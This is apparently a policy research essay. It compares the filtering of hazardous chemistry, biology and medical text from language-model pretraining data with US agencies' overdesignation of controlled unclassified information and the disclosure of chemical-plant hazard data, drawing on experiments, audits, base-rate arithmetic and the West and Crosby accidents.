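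How much this weakness matters depends on what the model adds to the text. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues argued that a model with a search tool would give limited help, because a person could use the same tool directly. That argument fits a chatbot that summarises a page, but it is weaker for an agent that can search for hours, compare sources and assemble an answer the user would not have found. The weakness can be useful if a developer controls access to the model, because they could keep sensitive text in a separate database for trusted users.

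The team also tried teaching the models false biology. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to rewrite the weapons-related papers with errors, then added the rewritten papers to the final stage of pretraining. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' WMDP scores. The team suspects that even false biology text made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the questions.

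### Anthropic's six classifiers

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless ones by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and a version of the model without the usual refusals wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP. The team then built six kinds of classifier.

| Classifier | How it recognises harmful text |
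|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | A small language model learns from labelled examples |
| Prompted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet applies written rules about what is harmful |
| Specialist model, fine-tuned | Software checks whether a model trained on harmful text predicts the document much better than an ordinary model does |
| Specialist model, prompted | Software makes a similar comparison using a model that has harmful examples in its prompt |
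| FastText | A very cheap program scores words and pairs of words |
| Name list | Software measures how densely listed names occur in the document |

To compare them, the team used the F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged documents that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

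A classifier that flags everything has perfect recall but poor precision, so it gets a low F1 score unless most of the documents are harmful. The prompted classifier had the highest F1 score, 0.96, and the fine-tuned one scored 0.94. The team left the name list out of this comparison because they had designed it to catch only some kinds of harm.

Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over an entire pretraining dataset would have cost too much, so the team scanned the data with the fine-tuned classifier and tested two additions to it. Adding the name list made no consistent difference. Adding the prompted classifier as a second step made the results worse, and the resulting model did slightly better on the harmful questions than a model trained on unfiltered data.

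Chen and colleagues suggest that the best scorer failed because the synthetic documents did not resemble real pretraining text. Every synthetic document directly answered an exam question, whereas a harmful detail on the web may take up one paragraph of a long review article. They also suspect that harm is too subtle to capture in a short set of written rules, while a fine-tuned classifier can learn from examples the distinctions that nobody has put into words. Another possible reason is that the prompted classifier ran on the same model that wrote the test documents, which may have made them unusually easy for it to sort.

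A high score on synthetic documents is therefore poor evidence that a filter will work. Developers would learn more from testing it on a sample of their real data, labeled by people who know the subject. They would also need to train a model on the filtered data, as Chen and colleagues did, because only that step revealed that the prompted classifier had failed.

### Why a fall of 2.9 points is a 33% reduction

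For the final comparison, the team used the fine-tuned classifier alone and removed documents that scored above 0.939. They drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples. The unfiltered model answered 33.7% of the harmful questions correctly and the filtered model 30.8%, each plus or minus 0.4 points.

This is a drop of 2.9 percentage points, but Chen and colleagues describe it as a reduction of 33%. They measure each score from the 25% that a model would get by guessing:

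- Unfiltered model: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above guessing
- Filtered model: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above guessing
- Reduction: (8.7 − 5.8) ÷ 8.7 = 33%

Subtracting correct guesses is reasonable, since random picks would be right a quarter of the time. But it makes a small change look large when the starting score is low. If a model has either learned an answer or picks one of the four at random, the unfiltered model had learned the answers to about 12 questions in every 100 and the filtered model to about 8. If the two margins of error are independent, the true reduction could be roughly 28% to 39%.

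The calculation also assumes that a model with no knowledge would score 25%, which is doubtful given WMDP's flaws. O'Brien and colleagues scored 46% on the biology questions by always choosing the longest answer, and Anthropic's unfiltered model scored well below that. With scores this low, a change in how a model guesses could affect its score as much as a change in its knowledge.

Calculated the same way, O'Brien and colleagues' best multiple-choice result, a fall from 43.0% to 34.0%, is a 50% reduction. The two figures are not directly comparable because the teams used different questions and models. Still, they suggest that filtering removed a substantial part of what the models would have learned, though a substantial part remained.

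Chen and colleagues found no significant loss on general knowledge, prose, code, or harmless chemistry and biology at their chosen threshold. Results in mathematics were noisier, with gains at some thresholds and losses at others. Performance on harmless chemistry and biology fell most when the filter was too aggressive. The experiment did not test whether later training could restore the lost knowledge.

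### Filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They could not train models large enough to show dangerous abilities (theirs had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters), so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a closely related subject.

Because people rarely label text token by token, the researchers generated labels with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. They chose 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, to cover whole phrases.

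This method is too slow for a full dataset, so the researchers trained a small classifier to reproduce the labels. It reads the text on both sides of each token, because a word such as "virus" can belong to medicine or to computing. The filter can then either leave a medical token in place without training the model to predict it, or replace the token with a placeholder.

Using placeholders had the larger effect. The biggest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When the researchers removed whole documents instead, the filtered model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly reduced their performance in biology and had no effect on subjects further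 from medicine.

Token filtering also made it easier to teach a model when to refuse. Earlier studies had found that removing toxic text could make models harder to control, because their training data contained fewer examples of what to avoid. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in refusals of other questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused medical and other questions at similar rates.

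O'Brien and colleagues suggest why toxic text and scientific knowledge differ. Rudeness requires no precise information, so a model can learn it almost anywhere. But a specialist fact appears in few documents, so a filter has a realistic chance of finding most of them.

### How much labelling errors matter

Rathi and Radford tested how labeling errors affect filtering by flipping some labels at random. Their best classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and flipping one label in ten would raise that to about 19%. Small increases in errors initially made filtering much less effective, but further increases did less additional damage.

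A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold. The filter then removes nearly all the medical text along with a lot of harmless text, but a large enough model can still learn the other subjects from what is left. This worked in models of up to 521 million parameters, although the more aggressive filters also lowered performance on all subjects. A developer with bad labels therefore loses more data and needs a larger model to make up for it.

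The labels do not have to be very detailed. A token classifier trained on labels for whole sentences or documents was only slightly worse than one trained on labels for individual tokens. A larger token classifier trained on labels from a weaker one outperformed it, but a document classifier trained in the same way did not. These results are encouraging for dangerous subjects, where few people are qualified to label text.

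A real filter's mistakes tend to cluster, which may make them harder to tolerate than random errors. For example, a classifier trained only on English could miss most of the hazardous documents in another language. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists filtering across languages and filtering non-text data among the unsolved problems.

### Chemistry and infrastructure

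None of the three experiments reports a separate result for chemical hazards. Chen and colleagues report one score for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards together, so their filter could have worked well on biology and hardly at all on chemistry. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier to keep chemistry texts, using them as examples of harmless material. Rathi and Radford removed only medical content.

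The success of filtering in biology may not carry over to chemistry. The biology keyword list worked as a first step because the literature it targeted uses specialised words that rarely appear elsewhere. The names of hazardous chemicals appear in a lot of ordinary text, so a chemical keyword list would probably send a larger share of harmless documents to the classifier.

The experiments did not include infrastructure documents, so they do not show whether a classifier could apply a test like the one for Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII). Measuring success would also be difficult. WMDP's questions cover biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, not the weak points of particular facilities. A comparable benchmark for facilities would need questions whose correct answers reveal real vulnerabilities, so its answer key would be sensitive.

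### What companies report

O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering in 2025, but none said precisely what or how much they removed, how they found it, or how they checked the results.

Two reports on 2026 models do describe filtering, but not for chemistry or infrastructure. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November, describes a filter for sexual content and personal data but gives no before-and-after test of it. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, published such a test for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters that it announced in October. The company removed material related to cyberattacks so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do.

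*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, while a version trained without the filtering solved 90.5%. The filtered model still solved more than twice as many tasks as the earlier Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%.

### Whether the results hold at frontier scale

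Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly 400 times as many parameters as the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained. Researchers disagree about whether results from small models apply at that size.

The case for optimism rests mainly on Rathi and Radford's measurements. Across models trained with very different amounts of computing power, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size, for both document and token filtering. If the trend continued, the largest models would benefit most. Filtering would also remain practical, because preparing examples does not take more resources for larger models.

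The opposing argument is that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, so a frontier model might learn a great deal from the few hazardous documents that every filter misses. It might also work out missing facts from harmless ones, or find what it needs with a search tool. Rathi and Radford themselves raise the possibilities that a model could learn from missed documents or use a search tool. They warn that the effect of filtering could grow with model size up to a point and then shrink, and they call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

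A developer could try to prevent this by filtering more broadly, but it would then lose more ordinary science, and the small experiments do not settle how much. Chen and colleagues protected harmless chemistry and biology while removing about a third of a weak model's measured advantage over guessing. Making a strong model unhelpful might require a much larger cut, and chemists and biologists would then lose correspondingly more.

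The figure of one seven-thousandth can also mislead, because it is a fraction of the computing power used to train the filtered model, not a fixed limit on that model's knowledge. Filtered models still got better at medical text as they grew, but more slowly. A very large filtered model could therefore have more knowledge of a hazardous subject than a small unfiltered one. Whether a model is safe to release depends on how much help it can give, and a widening gap between filtered and unfiltered models does not guarantee that this stays low.

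Moonshot's test fits that concern, since the cuts lowered the score while the model's overall hacking ability rose sharply. But it is weak evidence about pretraining filters, because Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training added after pretraining. Any hacking knowledge K3 had already absorbed would have remained. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, the company removed cyber data from its training corpus and from the simulated tasks the model practised on. Finding software flaws also depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to preserve.

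Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would be useful even if large models could partly overcome it. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge has to reason at length about a hazardous task, which gives monitoring software more to examine. This helps only if the model writes down its reasoning and someone is able to monitor it. A developer that releases an open-weight model cannot count on such monitoring, although filtering matters most for open-weight models.

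*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* calls for experiments on how realistic changes to training data affect frontier models. The most informative experiment would be to pretrain two large models that differ only in how their training data was filtered, then test both with and without search tools. This would cost far more than the existing studies, and the companies best able to pay for it disclose the least about their filters.

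## Overdesignation and overfiltering

Auditors and investigators have repeatedly criticised federal agencies for restricting unclassified information without good reason. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword filter was similarly overbroad, removing far more harmless web documents than hazardous ones. Officials restrict too much largely because agencies punish them for releasing too much and seldom for withholding too much. Filters, by contrast, remove too much because hazardous documents are so rare that even a low error rate on harmless text produces more wrong removals than right ones.

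### Why officials overmark

An official deciding whether to mark a report takes a greater personal risk by leaving it unmarked. If someone misuses the unmarked report, her superiors can trace the release to her, whereas people who could have used a needlessly marked report may never learn that it exists, so they don't complain. The 9/11 Commission found this imbalance across the intelligence agencies. Employees who shared information risked criminal, civil or administrative penalties and gained little, while those who withheld it faced no punishment.

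Almost two decades later, Elizabeth Goitein gave a Senate committee much the same account (*Statement of Elizabeth Goitein*, 2023). Goitein, a director at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, testified that nobody had ever faced serious consequences for wrongly classifying information, and that agencies had no way to identify the employees who did it. One of her examples of overclassification is a Navy report on shark attacks that stayed classified until 1958, although it included a 1916 article from a museum magazine.

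Goitein also collected insiders' estimates of overclassification. A Reagan official thought that only 10% of classification protected legitimate secrets, while a Defense Department official under George W. Bush put overclassification at 50%. Such different guesses suggest that nobody had measured it.

Goitein and the Commission were mainly describing classified information. The penalties for releasing unclassified information are usually milder, so fear probably contributes less to overmarking it. But it is easier to mark, because many more people may do so and they need less justification. An employee can add a label in seconds, or a template can add it automatically, whereas someone has to read and assess a document to decide that it needs no label. The Brennan Center attributes overclassification partly to the ease of classifying, the other demands on officials' time, and the wish to conceal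 misconduct or incompetence.

### Few checks on who applied the labels

In the mid-2000s most agencies did little to counter these incentives. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, formerly the General Accounting Office) surveyed 26 agencies for *Information Sharing* (2006), asking which labels they used for sensitive but unclassified information and what rules governed them. The agencies reported 56 labels, 16 of which belonged to the Energy Department.

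Of the 20 agencies that reported who could apply their labels, 13 did not limit who could apply at least one of them. At NASA, about 20,000 civil servants and 80,000 contract employees could apply a label. Twelve of 23 agencies had no policy for training the people who made labeling decisions, and 18 of 23 had no procedure for checking how accurate those decisions were.

Agencies also defined the same label differently. Thirteen agencies used the label For Official Use Only, with at least five definitions among them. A state homeland security official in Delaware complained that agencies often put different labels on the same material. Police and fire services told GAO that they alternated between receiving too little information and too much, and that several agencies sometimes sent them the same report.

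GAO relied on what agencies told it about their own rules and did not check a sample of documents, so its survey cannot show how many labels were wrong. It does show that most agencies had no way to find out. GAO warned that weak controls could lead agencies to restrict too much information or too little. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, reported that state and local partners had sometimes posted its sensitive information on public websites. Eleven agencies doubted that others could protect the information they received, which gave these agencies another reason to share less.

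A few agencies had stricter rules. The Secret Service let only people with the power to classify information apply its label, and the Energy Department required trained reviewers to apply or remove its label for unclassified nuclear information. GAO later closed its recommendations as implemented, citing the 2010 order that created the present CUI programme and the first guidance under it. GAO did not base that decision on evidence that officials had started labelling more accurately.

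### Misuse of the transport security label

The House Oversight Committee's *Pseudo-Classification of Executive Branch Documents* (2014) provides better evidence about individual decisions. It investigated how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) used the label Sensitive Security Information (SSI). TSA had an office of career staff who specialised in the label. The administrator could overrule them but was supposed to explain the decision in writing.

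According to the House Oversight Democrats (2014), investigators interviewed four current and former employees of TSA's Sensitive Security Information (SSI) office and obtained hundreds of pages of documents. They concluded that TSA had used the SSI label to keep some information from the public. In 2009, for instance, news organisations requested a video of Congressman Jason Chaffetz passing through an airport checkpoint. The SSI office found nothing sensitive in it, but senior officials disagreed, and TSA released the video with the pat-down search blurred. Internal emails support this account. Andrew Colsky, a former director of the office, also described pressure to label embarrassing papers about body scanners, but acknowledged that he had heard some of this second-hand.

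TSA also released information that its specialists wanted to protect. In 2008 its public affairs staff posted body scanner images online after the SSI office had designated them sensitive. The government later refused to give the privacy group EPIC 2,000 images from such scanners. Press officers told reporters that air marshals had been aboard particular flights, yet TSA fired an air marshal, Robert MacLean, for revealing a plan to remove marshals from some flights. TSA labelled that information SSI only after he disclosed it.

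In these cases, the agency's interests seem to have mattered more than the documents' contents. But four interviews with staff from one office, which had often lost arguments with its superiors, cannot show how common such cases were. At the House Oversight Committee's hearing on the findings, Patrice McDermott, who led a coalition of open-government groups, said she did not know that misuse was "all that prevalent" across the government. She added that outsiders usually hear about it only when there is a problem.

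McDermott described one way a label can save an agency work. She cited a news report on internal National Security Agency emails, in which an official wrote that the agency could deny requests for classified and For Official Use Only papers but might have to process other requests. The 2010 order forbids agencies to use a marking this way.

The committee credited TSA with significant improvements after the investigation began, and at the hearing a TSA official described a new handbook and mandatory annual training. But complaints continued. A House subcommittee objected to TSA's use of the label again in 2016, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General. *TSA Found to be Abusing Pseudo-Classification System (Again)*, by the government watchdog POGO, quotes a report in which an inspector general accused TSA of "abusing its stewardship" of the label.

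### Missing marks and needless limits at the Pentagon

The Defense Department has published numbers on its markings, but most of them do not measure overdesignation. The best-known figure comes from the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Implementation and Oversight of the Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023), which examined 300 documents that nine military offices had identified as CUI. It found that 48% lacked a designation indicator, a box on the first page that names the responsible office, the category of information and any extra limits on sharing.

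In *48% vs 9%?*, a podcast for defence contractors, Summit 7 compared this figure with the 9% that the Pentagon's CUI website gave for the same year and asked which was right. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *DoD Policy and Training on Dissemination Controls for Controlled Unclassified Information* (2026) shows where both figures came from. They measure the same omission, but different people counted it in different documents.

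| Who checked | What they checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector general, 2023 audit | 300 documents from nine offices | 48% had no box |
| Pentagon organisations, on their own work | More than 48,000 documents from 2023 | 9% had no box |
| Pentagon organisations, on their own work | 26,000 documents from 2024 | 11% had no box |
| Inspector general, 2026 advisory | 40 types of document from one operation | 70% had no box or used the old For Official Use Only label |

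The 48% is not an estimate for the whole department, because the auditors did not draw a statistical sample and failure rates varied widely between offices. At one Army command, all 44 documents lacked the box, while at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency only 2 of 43 did. Three offices accounted for 110 of the 145 failures, and the failure rate across the other six was 20%. Officials at those three offices partly blamed databases and forms that still inserted the old label automatically.

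The 9% figure comes from many more documents, but the organisations were checking their own work. The inspector general believes the problem is more widespread than the website suggests. The real rate is unknown, and it could be well above 9% and still well below 48%.

Neither figure shows how many documents the Pentagon controls needlessly. The 2023 auditors checked whether the markings were complete on documents that offices had already identified as CUI, but did not ask whether each document deserved protection. If a box is missing, a later reader cannot tell why the document needs protection or who may see it, and may restrict it too much or too little.

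The 2026 advisory comes closer to measuring overdesignation. It covered 40 types of document from earlier reviews of military aid to Ukraine. Only 12 had the box, and all 12 limited sharing more tightly than the ordinary CUI rules do. Eight allowed sharing only with federal employees, or with federal employees and contractors. The official definitions of those limits exclude Congress, although an official at the National Archives had told the 2023 auditors that nobody intended this.

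The inspector general suspects that employees chose these limits by default, partly because their guidance was confusing. The mandatory training listed "None" as an option but did not explain when to choose it. The Pentagon's website also listed a blank line as a marking error, so an employee who correctly left it empty would appear to have made a mistake. The inspector general recommended making "None" the default, and the department agreed. Twelve types of document from one operation are weak evidence about the whole Pentagon, but they show how the design of a form can encourage people to restrict information.

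### The arithmetic of rare documents

A filter can remove too much even if its designers have no reason to prefer removal. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of a developer's 100 million documents is hazardous, which makes 10,000 hazardous documents and 99,990,000 harmless ones. Their filter catches 95% of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but most developers would be satisfied with such a filter.

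- Hazardous documents removed: 95% of 10,000 = 9,500
- Harmless documents removed: 1% of 99,990,000 = 999,900
- Share of removals that are hazardous: 9,500 ÷ 1,009,400 = 0.9%

The filter removes about 105 harmless documents for each hazardous one. For half of the documents it removes to be hazardous, it could wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,500 harmless documents.

A developer might not notice this problem in testing. If the test set contained 10,000 hazardous and 10,000 harmless documents, the same filter would flag 9,500 of the hazardous documents and 100 of the harmless ones, so about 99% of its removals would be correct. The filter's error rates are the same in both cases, and only the share of hazardous documents in the data, known as the base rate, differs. Federal offices seldom face such a low base rate. An office that inspects chemical plants, for example, produces a high proportion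 of sensitive papers.

Suppose the developer adds a second filter that also catches 95% of hazardous documents and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, and that the two filters make mistakes independently. The developer can remove only the documents that both filters flag, or every document that at least one of them flags.

| Rule | Hazardous removed | Hazardous missed | Harmless removed | Share of removals that are hazardous |
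|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 9,500 | 500 | 999,900 | 0.9% |
| Both checks flag it | 9,025 | 975 | 19,998 | 31% |
| Either check flags it | 9,975 | 25 | 2,979,702 | 0.3% |

Requiring both checks to agree keeps 98% of the harmless documents that the first check alone would have removed, but the filter then misses nearly twice as many hazardous ones. The second check can be slow and resource-intensive because it only examines the 1% of documents that the first one flagged. It also makes human review more realistic. At two minutes per document, one specialist would need about 17 working years to read everything the first check flagged, but only about six months to read what both flagged.

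Real checks are rarely independent. If the developer trained both on similar examples, both might wrongly flag a poison control leaflet as hazardous. If the second check cleared only half of the first one's false positives, the developer would still lose about 500,000 harmless documents. A second check therefore helps most if it works differently from the first, for example, if the first searches for keywords and the second classifies the flagged passages by meaning.

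False positives also tend to cluster in certain subjects. A filter for chemical hazards will rarely flag recipes or football reports. Suppose it wrongly removes 1% of a dataset of 100 million documents, and 300,000 of these false positives are among the 1 million harmless documents on toxicology, chemical safety and emergency medicine. The model would then lose 30% of the harmless text on those subjects, which the overall rate of 1% would not show.

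### Which way to err

Even good checks will leave some documents in doubt, and someone has to decide what happens to them. Under the 2010 order, an agency must not designate information as CUI if there is significant doubt that it qualifies. John Fitzpatrick, then director of the Information Security Oversight Office, told the House Oversight Committee that this rule was meant to minimise unnecessary control. O'Brien and colleagues made the opposite choice in *Deep Ignorance*, setting a low threshold so that their filter would remove doubtful documents.

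A simple calculation shows what each choice assumes. Let p be the probability that a document is hazardous, H the harm from keeping a hazardous document and L the loss from removing a harmless one. Removal is the better choice when:

p × H > (1 − p) × L

This is the same as requiring p > L ÷ (H + L). If both mistakes are equally bad, the developer should remove a document only when it is more likely than not to be hazardous. If keeping a hazardous document is much worse than removing a harmless one, removal makes sense at a much lower probability.

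O'Brien and colleagues' classifier used a threshold of 0.0105. If its scores were true probabilities, that threshold would be right when keeping a hazardous document did about 94 times as much harm as losing a harmless one. The scores may not match the real odds, so this figure is only a rough guide to how cautious the filter was.

The order doesn't say how sure an official must be before designating a document. A threshold of 80% would imply that a needless control is four times as bad as a missed one. This is less reckless than it looks for documents that might expose a weakness in a chemical plant, because they usually fit a category clearly. The doubtful documents are more often routine papers. The rule also has to counteract officials' incentives to mark documents. If fear of blame makes an official exaggerate the danger, a rule that favours openness can produce a more balanced decision.

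The order's default makes most sense when an agency holds the only copy of a document and the public has a claim to it, because withholding the document then deprives everyone. In principle the agency can lift a needless control later, whereas it cannot take back a release. In practice the control can last for years because nobody reviews it. Only two of the agencies in GAO's 2006 survey set time limits on their labels.

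Removing doubtful documents is easier to defend when filtering training data. People can still read a discarded article, and the model may learn the same harmless facts from other documents. A missed hazardous document may matter more, since specialist facts appear in few places and nobody can recall a released open-weight model. These arguments depend on a severe hazard and plentiful harmless information. They are weak for a rare paper on treating a particular kind of poisoning, which may have no substitute in the dataset.

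AI developers, like officials who decide whether to mark a document as controlled, have a reason to be overcautious. If a model helps someone build a weapon, its developer can expect public blame and perhaps lawsuits, while few users will notice if filtering leaves the model knowing less toxicology. But customers will complain if the model is bad at chemistry. The developer therefore has a reason to avoid overfiltering subjects that customers use heavily or that popular tests cover, but little such reason for a subject that matters to a few hundred poison specialists.

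A developer could set different defaults for different topics, removing doubtful documents about producing weapons but keeping those about medical treatment, safe storage, detection and regulation. TSA's guidance offers a starting point for judging doubtful documents. According to the agency's official at the 2014 hearing, reviewers consider how useful the information would be to an adversary, how detailed it is, whether it is already public and how old it is. A classifier or a specialist could judge usefulness and detail from the text. Whether the information is public would help less, since nearly everything in a web dataset is already public.

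### Chemical inventories in West and Crosby

An accident in Texas shows who may be harmed when information about hazards does not reach people. On 17 April 2013, a fire at a fertiliser company in the town of West caused an explosion that killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders. The company had reported its chemical stocks to the state, as the community right-to-know law required, but not to the federal chemical security programme, whose officials did not know about them.

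Secrecy did not cause these deaths. The state had the inventory, but an inventory protects people only if those who might need it understand what it means. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents, found that the firefighters had too little training on the hazard and no proper plan for a fire at the site.

In 2014 the Texas attorney general, Greg Abbott, ruled that the state could withhold chemical inventories it had previously released, on the grounds that they might help terrorists. Emergency services could still see them. Abbott suggested that residents ask companies directly what they stored, so residents first had to work out which companies to ask.

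The second accident happened in Crosby, near Houston, in 2017. Floods from Hurricane Harvey cut the power that kept chemicals cold at an Arkema plant, and the chemicals caught fire over several days. The authorities evacuated everyone within a mile and a half. Arkema at first declined to publish its full inventory, citing security. According to the Chemical Safety Board, 21 people, including police officers who had driven through the fumes, sought medical attention after exposure.

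Publishing the inventory would not have prevented the fire and might not have prevented those injuries. Officers on a road beside the plant needed timely warnings more than a long list of chemicals. But residents had to decide whether to leave, when to return and whether to worry about the smoke without knowing what might be in it. The company weighed their interest in knowing against the risk of an attack, and residents had no say in the decision.

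These cases support giving responders full inventories in advance and telling residents at least what the main hazards are and what to do about them. They do not show that every detail of a site should be public. A resident deciding whether to evacuate needs to know how dangerous the smoke is, but does not need a plan of the plant's security system. An agency or a filter that treats both as "chemical facility information" will withhold more than it needs to.

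### What a filtered model might not know

The firefighters in West also illustrate what could be lost if a filter removes too much. A volunteer who receives a list of chemicals needs to know how each one behaves in a fire, how far away to stand and how to help someone who has breathed it in. A language model could explain this in ordinary words if its training data had covered it. But the relevant manuals, accident reports and medical articles name hazardous substances and describe the harm they do, so a filter that looks for those features will tend to flag these documents.

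The same problem could affect other protective work. Hospital pharmacists, factory safety officers and engineers who design gas detectors all need to know about dangerous chemicals, as do people who write regulations or prepare responses to attacks.

Published experiments have barely tested whether filtering makes a model lose safety knowledge, so that loss remains possible. Chen and colleagues' reassuring result for harmless chemistry and biology came from general exam questions. Such questions barely test knowledge of emergency treatment or incompatible materials in a warehouse, so a model could answer them well and still have lost much of the safety literature.

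A gap in a model's knowledge may also be harder to notice than a missing document. A person who requests a withheld report usually learns that the agency has refused it. A filtered model's response might acknowledge the gap, but it might also be fluent and wrong. A wrong answer about first aid could be worse than none. A developer can reduce this risk by connecting the model to approved safety manuals, though this works better for a hospital with a well-designed system than for someone running a downloaded model offline.

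Developers could measure the loss directly by asking toxicologists, firefighters and emergency doctors to write questions from their own work, then comparing the answers of models trained with and without the filter. They could also have specialists read a random sample of removed documents from each subject. If the filter had removed 30% of the harmless toxicology in the dataset, a sample of a few hundred toxicology documents would reveal it.

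### How much overremoval to accept

There is a good case for tolerating some of these losses. A filter that never removed harmless documents would have to keep every doubtful one. Developers can replace the harmless documents they lose with similar text, and filtering had only small effects on general ability in the published experiments. If filtering makes a mass-casualty attack even slightly less likely, it may be reasonable to accept a model that is a little worse at chemistry.

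As the filter becomes stricter, it removes more harmless documents for each additional hazardous one. In the invented example, a developer who moves from requiring both checks to using the first check alone removes 475 more hazardous documents and about 980,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 2,100 harmless documents for each hazardous one. Moving to the rule that either check is enough removes another 475 hazardous documents, along with about 4,200 harmless ones for each.

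The extra removals achieve little if the hazardous documents they catch repeat what the model can learn from documents that the filter still misses. But removing the only clear account of a crucial step could be worth losing thousands of harmless articles. The strictest version of O'Brien and colleagues' filter seems to have gained little from its extra removals.

A developer could therefore start with a strict first check and then focus on restoring documents it flagged by mistake, beginning with the safety and medical subjects where false positives do the most damage. Wrongly restoring a document could add to the model's hazardous knowledge, so the specialists who review doubtful cases need to know how severe the hazard is as well as how useful the document might be. The developer should also hold those specialists accountable both for keeping hazardous documents and for removing useful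 ones. If it reprimands them only for keeping hazardous documents, they will learn to remove anything doubtful, much as officials learned to mark doubtful information as controlled.

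## Withholding information that is already public

Even a perfect filter would leave hazardous documents where the developer found them, usually on the public web. The US government faced a similar limit when it restricted details about chemical plants that people could partly work out from other sources. The main example is the accident scenarios that companies must write for regulators. Congress first said that the public should see these scenarios, then restricted them before they went online.

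### Accident scenarios and the 1999 law

A chemical release in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and Congress later added accident prevention rules to the Clean Air Act. Any facility that holds large amounts of certain hazardous chemicals must send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a risk management plan. Four of the plan's nine sections describe hypothetical accidents, both worst-case and more likely ones, and estimate how far the effects could reach and how many people live within that distance. About 15,000 facilities had filed plans by April 2000, according to the EPA and Department of Justice's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000).

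EPA considered posting the plans online. The FBI and other agencies objected that anyone in the world could then search anonymously for a plant to attack. EPA agreed to keep the scenarios off the internet, but the Freedom of Information Act might still have required it to release them electronically. In 1999 Congress passed the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act, which exempted the scenario sections from the Freedom of Information Act. It also limited public access for at least a year while the government compared the risks of internet posting with the safety benefits of disclosure.

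The law restricted how officials could present the information more than it restricted the facts themselves. An official who wilfully released the four sections, a database built from them, or a state or national ranking of facilities could face criminal penalties of up to $1 million for a year's violations. But the official could still tell residents everything in the scenarios by rewording it. Each plan's executive summary, which briefly describes the possible consequences of an accident, stayed public. Nearly every facility also had to hold a public meeting or post a notice summarising its scenarios, and any facility could publish its own scenarios in full.

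The law punished only wilful disclosure, but EPA found that many state and local officials refused to obtain the scenarios or discuss them because they feared disclosing something by accident.

### What the two assessments found

The Department of Justice's *Assessment of the Increased Risk of Terrorist or Other Criminal Activity* (2000) called the risk of an attempt to cause a catastrophic chemical release "real and credible". Nobody had yet succeeded at an American industrial site, but police had caught domestic groups planning to try twice in two years.

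The department ranked the data by how much it would help an attacker. Estimates of the harm each site could do to its surroundings came first, because they would let someone compare sites. Details about how a release might happen came second. Information about safety equipment came last, partly because the public could already get much of it elsewhere.

The department accepted that some of the worrying content was already public. But turning it into a guide to targets took effort and technical skill, whereas a searchable set of scenarios would offer "one-stop shopping" to anonymous users anywhere. The department thought take-home paper copies would pose a similar risk, since anyone could scan and post them online.

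In assessing the benefits of disclosure, EPA argued that publicity gives companies a reason to prevent accidents. Facilities had reported about 1,900 serious accidents in five years, with 33 deaths and 8,300 injuries. EPA pointed to the government's published national inventory of toxic emissions, in which reported emissions had fallen by 43% since 1988 while industrial production rose by 28%. It acknowledged that other factors contributed to the decline.

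EPA also collected figures on how people use such information. Local emergency planning committees, which keep chemical records for about 560,000 facilities, received about 3,500 requests a year, or roughly one per committee. The public was at least 250 times more likely to look at the environmental data on Scorecard, a website run by the Environmental Defense Fund. Scorecard, which ranked facilities and explained the health effects of their emissions, drew more than half a million page views a month, while another website that offered the raw emissions data drew 240,000 searches a year. Page views and searches are different measures, but the gap is large enough to suggest that explaining the data attracts many more users.

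EPA and the Justice Department both believed that people use information more when it is easy to reach and someone has interpreted it, though EPA was thinking of residents and the Justice Department of terrorists. EPA added that motivated and skilled people could already estimate the consequences of an accident "with relative ease" from public data and models. If EPA was right, making access harder would put off curious residents more reliably than it would stop a capable attacker.

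### What the reading rooms changed

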